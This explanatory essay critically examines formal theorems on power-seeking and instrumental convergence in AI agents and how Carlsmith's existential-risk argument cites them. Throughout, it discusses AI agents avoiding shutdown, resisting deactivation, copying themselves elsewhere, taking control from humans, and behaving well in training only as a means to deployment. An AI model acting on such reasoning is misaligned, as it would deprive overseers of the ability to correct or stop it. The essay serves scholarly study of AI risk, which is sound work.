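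Suppose there are n recurrent states, and for each one the discounted visits add up to more than one. Then, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That means at least two thirds of these goals with two such states, and at least 99% with ninety-nine. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, every recurrent state the agent can reach meets the requirement.

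The result also requires that no reward is negative, because an agent whose task is to avoid penalties may do better by shutting down. For example, if shutting down gives a reward of −1 and each of the three visits gives −2, shutting down is better. After the swap, shutting down gives −2 and staying on gives a total of −3, so shutting down is still better.

Krakovna and Kramar answer part of the complaint about random goals, because they exclude every goal that conflicts with what the agent did in training. But they treat the remaining goals as equally likely, so training has no influence on how the agent values anything new. Thorstad thinks this is implausible for current systems, which learn general features of situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. He allows that training may include too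 little experience of shutdown requests, but says this argument is separate from the theorem.

CoinRun supports his criticism. If every goal compatible with training were equally likely, an agent in a level where the coin had been moved could value the new states in almost any way, and would have no particular reason to run to the end. The agent ran to the end because training had also shaped its behaviour in new levels, though not in the way the designers wanted.

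However, the goals do not have to be exactly equally likely for the theorem to apply. If each swapped goal is at least a tenth as likely as the original, and there are ninety-nine suitable recurrent states, the odds are still at least 9.9 to 1 in favour of avoiding shutdown. In general, with n such states and each swapped goal at least c times as likely as the original, the odds are at least nc to 1. So if there are many such states, a modest bias towards accepting shutdown would not be enough to make the agent likely to accept it. But if the agent has learned to accept shutdown as a general rule, c could be far smaller than 1/n, and then the theorem gives no reason to expect resistance. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

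## How were the theorems used to argue for existential risk, and did they support it?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued in six steps that AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from AI. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand what they could gain by holding power over people. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

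| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, but still look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
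| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith was not confident in the figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022, his estimate had risen above 10%.

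### What the theorems add to Carlsmith's case

Instrumental convergence matters mainly for the 40% on the difficulty of building safe systems and the 65% on harmful power-seeking. Carlsmith's version concerns a system that plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives. He argued that by default we should expect that, in some physically possible situation, such a system would seek power in ways its designers did not intend. He reasoned informally that power helps with almost any objective, and that a system that understands this has an incentive to get it.

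Carlsmith mentions the theorems only in footnotes. One footnote, attached to this reasoning, cites Turner's 2019 preprint for "a formal version of a similar argument", and another cites Turner and colleagues for a more formal definition of power. He doesn't discuss what the theorems assume or how the proofs work.

Carlsmith's argument is similar to Turner's, but they differ in important ways. Carlsmith wanted to avoid relying on models of agents that maximize a utility function, whereas the preprint is about exactly optimal policies. Carlsmith also starts with a system whose objectives are already problematic, while Turner counted good and bad goals together. Finally, Carlsmith's conclusion is about what a system would do in some possible situation, which might never arise. So either the theorems or Carlsmith's thesis could be true even if the other were false.

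Carlsmith called his thesis an empirical claim and described how it could fail. For example, an AI system might run an electricity grid that serves two towns, and a flaw in its objectives might make it supply only one of them during certain storms. It could plan cleverly to do this without ever considering plans to gain power. Training could make such systems common, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. Carlsmith suspected that this would be a "delicate dance", because the system would have to understand how useful power is and still consistently ignore it. The theorems about optimal policies can't settle whether training would produce such systems, because a system that overlooks its best plans is not following an optimal policy.

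Carlsmith's evidence from real systems was an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. In one respect this is better evidence than a theorem, because it concerns behaviour that agents learned. But the environment was very simple, and Carlsmith noted that the trainers weren't trying to discourage the agents from seizing objects.

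Carlsmith's case would lose very little without the footnotes, because none of his probabilities rests on a theorem. He also said that this part of the argument was one of the places where its abstractions were most likely to mislead, and a proof that starts from similar abstractions can't remove that worry. A reader who took the footnotes to mean that mathematicians had confirmed the argument would be more confident than the theorems justify.

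The theorems do illustrate one of Carlsmith's suggestions, that systems with short-term objectives would have weaker incentives to seek power because many ways of gaining power only bring benefits later. In the five-state environment, an impatient agent often does better by shutting down. Carlsmith doubted that developers could rely on short-term objectives, since people will want AI systems to run companies and manage long scientific projects.

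Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith counted goals without citing Turner. He argued that many different objectives would give a strategically aware system a reason to behave well in training, since good behaviour leads to deployment, which brings influence, while fewer objectives involve wanting to behave well for its own sake. He took this as some reason to think that a system that behaves well in training may be doing so only as a means to something else. Counting within orbits would not settle the comparison, because training does not give every permuted goal equal weight. Carlsmith also mentioned the opposite possibility, that the best performers will be the systems that care about the training criteria for their own sake.

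Turner and Tadepalli cite Carlsmith's report in their 2022 paper to explain why power-seeking would be dangerous. Their theorem does not address that question.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Turner initially claimed much more for his results than Carlsmith did. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he wrote that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. He also thought an agent's best plans were unlikely to involve the "relatively smaller" part of the future in which it cooperates with humans, and wrote that his results "translate that hunch into mathematics". But he acknowledged in the same post that the results do not prove that seeking POWER is bad for other agents or hard to discourage.

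The claim about shutdown is too strong. Real agents can rarely guarantee an outcome, and replacing the choice between *A* and *B* with a coin toss removed the guarantee that most reward functions favor staying on. The claim about cooperation has a different problem, which a small example illustrates.

Suppose a far-sighted agent can shut down, cooperate with people or take control from them. Shutting down leads to one lasting outcome, cooperating gives it a choice of two others, and taking control gives it a choice of three more. If all six outcomes have different rewards, shutting down is best in one sixth of the ways to assign those rewards, cooperating in two sixths and taking control in three sixths. If cooperating instead leads to three outcomes and taking control to two, shutting down is still best in one sixth, but cooperating is best in three sixths and taking control in two sixths.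 The agent tends to avoid shutdown in both cases, but whether it tends to take control depends on how many outcomes the modeller assigns to each option, which the theorems don't determine.

By 2021 Turner and colleagues were more careful. They wrote that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledged that their paper does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

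Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk depends on this unproved step. That case requires agents that would pursue some aim so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop such an agent, but not why it would want to disempower them.

This is mostly right, though it slightly understates the relevance of shutdown to Carlsmith's argument. He counts unintended resistance to shutdown as a form of power-seeking, so a result about shutdown bears on his fourth premise. But that premise requires over $1 trillion of damage, and a system could resist shutdown by hiding a copy of itself on another computer and do little further harm. Even given damage on that scale, Carlsmith put the chance of full disempowerment at only 40%.

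One possible argument for the conjecture is that keeping options open is valuable, so an agent might take resources from people both to widen its own choices and to stop people from narrowing them. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also found that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options but denied that this gives them a reason to disempower humanity. Disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. In the example above, Gallow's point would add outcomes to the side of cooperation, though someone who thinks a machine in full control could recreate anything that cooperation offers would add them to the other side.

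Thorstad adds that valuing something is different from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a good reply to anyone who infers "agents will seize power" directly from "power is useful". It has less force against the theorems, because a reward function in an MDP can already include an agent's scruples, and the optimal policy then depends on those as well as the money. The theorems are again weak here because they leave out training.

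Thorstad is also sceptical of the informal argument. He accepts that some misalignment is likely, but argues that an AI system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is no threat to humanity. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

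This is some evidence against the idea that advanced systems will take instructions absurdly literally, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with real power. As Carlsmith had already written, capable systems will probably understand what we want, and the main difficulty is getting them to pursue it.

### Turner's change of mind

In a 2023 note on the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner objected to its "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He expected the post to harm readers' intuitions unless they had first absorbed his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

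An optimal policy maximizes reward by definition. In training, however, reward is only a signal that an algorithm uses to adjust the system. The trained system may pursue something else, as the CoinRun agent did. A theorem about optimal policies for reaching the coin would not predict that agent's behaviour.

Turner's objection therefore weakens the theorems more than it weakens Carlsmith's argument, which concerns whatever objectives a system ends up planning with. Carlsmith had already warned in 2021 that these objectives could differ from the training criteria.

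Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had raised related objections with Turner years earlier. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and take infinite computing power to find, so studying it could mislead people about systems they might actually build. He added that the goals systems learn might be very different from the reward functions Turner counted. For instance, training might be good at producing systems that follow rules but bad at producing ones that plan towards outcomes. Turner replied that it makes sense to understand a simplified case first and then ask which real-world differences matter. Ngo answered that some simplified models worsen people's understanding of the real thing.

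Turner later conceded that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that failing to listen had greatly reduced his work's impact. But he still thought the theorems offered some interesting insight into the goals a system represents internally and uses to make plans, as distinct from the reward function used to train it.

This would bring them closer to the planning systems that worry Carlsmith. If a system ranks possible outcomes and plans for the ones it ranks highest, one can ask how permuting those rankings would change its plans. But to draw conclusions about a real system, one would need to know which outcomes it represents and which rankings its training was likely to produce. For the rankings, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem assumes that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

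Turner adds in his 2023 note that the 2022 paper treated reward functions more realistically, so his objection to the earlier work does not directly apply to the 2022 theorem.

### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a version of instrumental convergence that does not depend on rewards or MDPs. His agents assign a utility to each final outcome and maximize expected utility. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are assignments of probabilities to outcomes. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random, with every permutation of an assignment as likely as the original.

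If one option allows an agent to bring about every lottery that another allows, and some others too, a random agent is more likely to choose the wider option. If the wider option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

Gallow had warned that one can define power in a way that makes it trivially worth having, which may make these results sound too obvious to matter. Tarsney answers that they also show what risks an agent may take for power. If a position would widen an agent's range of possibilities in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney admits that real options are rarely so easy to compare, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

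His proof that power can't rank every pair of options uses a choice of this kind. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest prefers the first option, which guarantees a utility of 1, while the second has an expected utility of 5/6. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest prefers the second option, which has an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether agents tend to be satisfied with most outcomes or only a few.

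The difficulty disappears if an option offers absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility could do better, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Even these agents might not seek it if their prospects were already very good or if the attempt would sacrifice too much of what they value. Instrumental convergence may have little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where none has a realistic chance of near-absolute power and seeking it is risky.

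This fits Carlsmith's account of why people often seem uninterested in power, in which most would never try to build a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. It also limits how far Tarsney's defence supports Carlsmith's argument, because Carlsmith did not assume that a single AI system would dominate the world. He thought humanity could also lose power to many systems of similar ability that compete and cooperate with one another, and Tarsney's results predict much less in that scenario.

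Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but would go along with anything one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without disempowering the others. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't defer to one another. An AI system whose goals conflicted with ours might compete with us in this way, but Tarsney gives no argument that real systems will have such goals.
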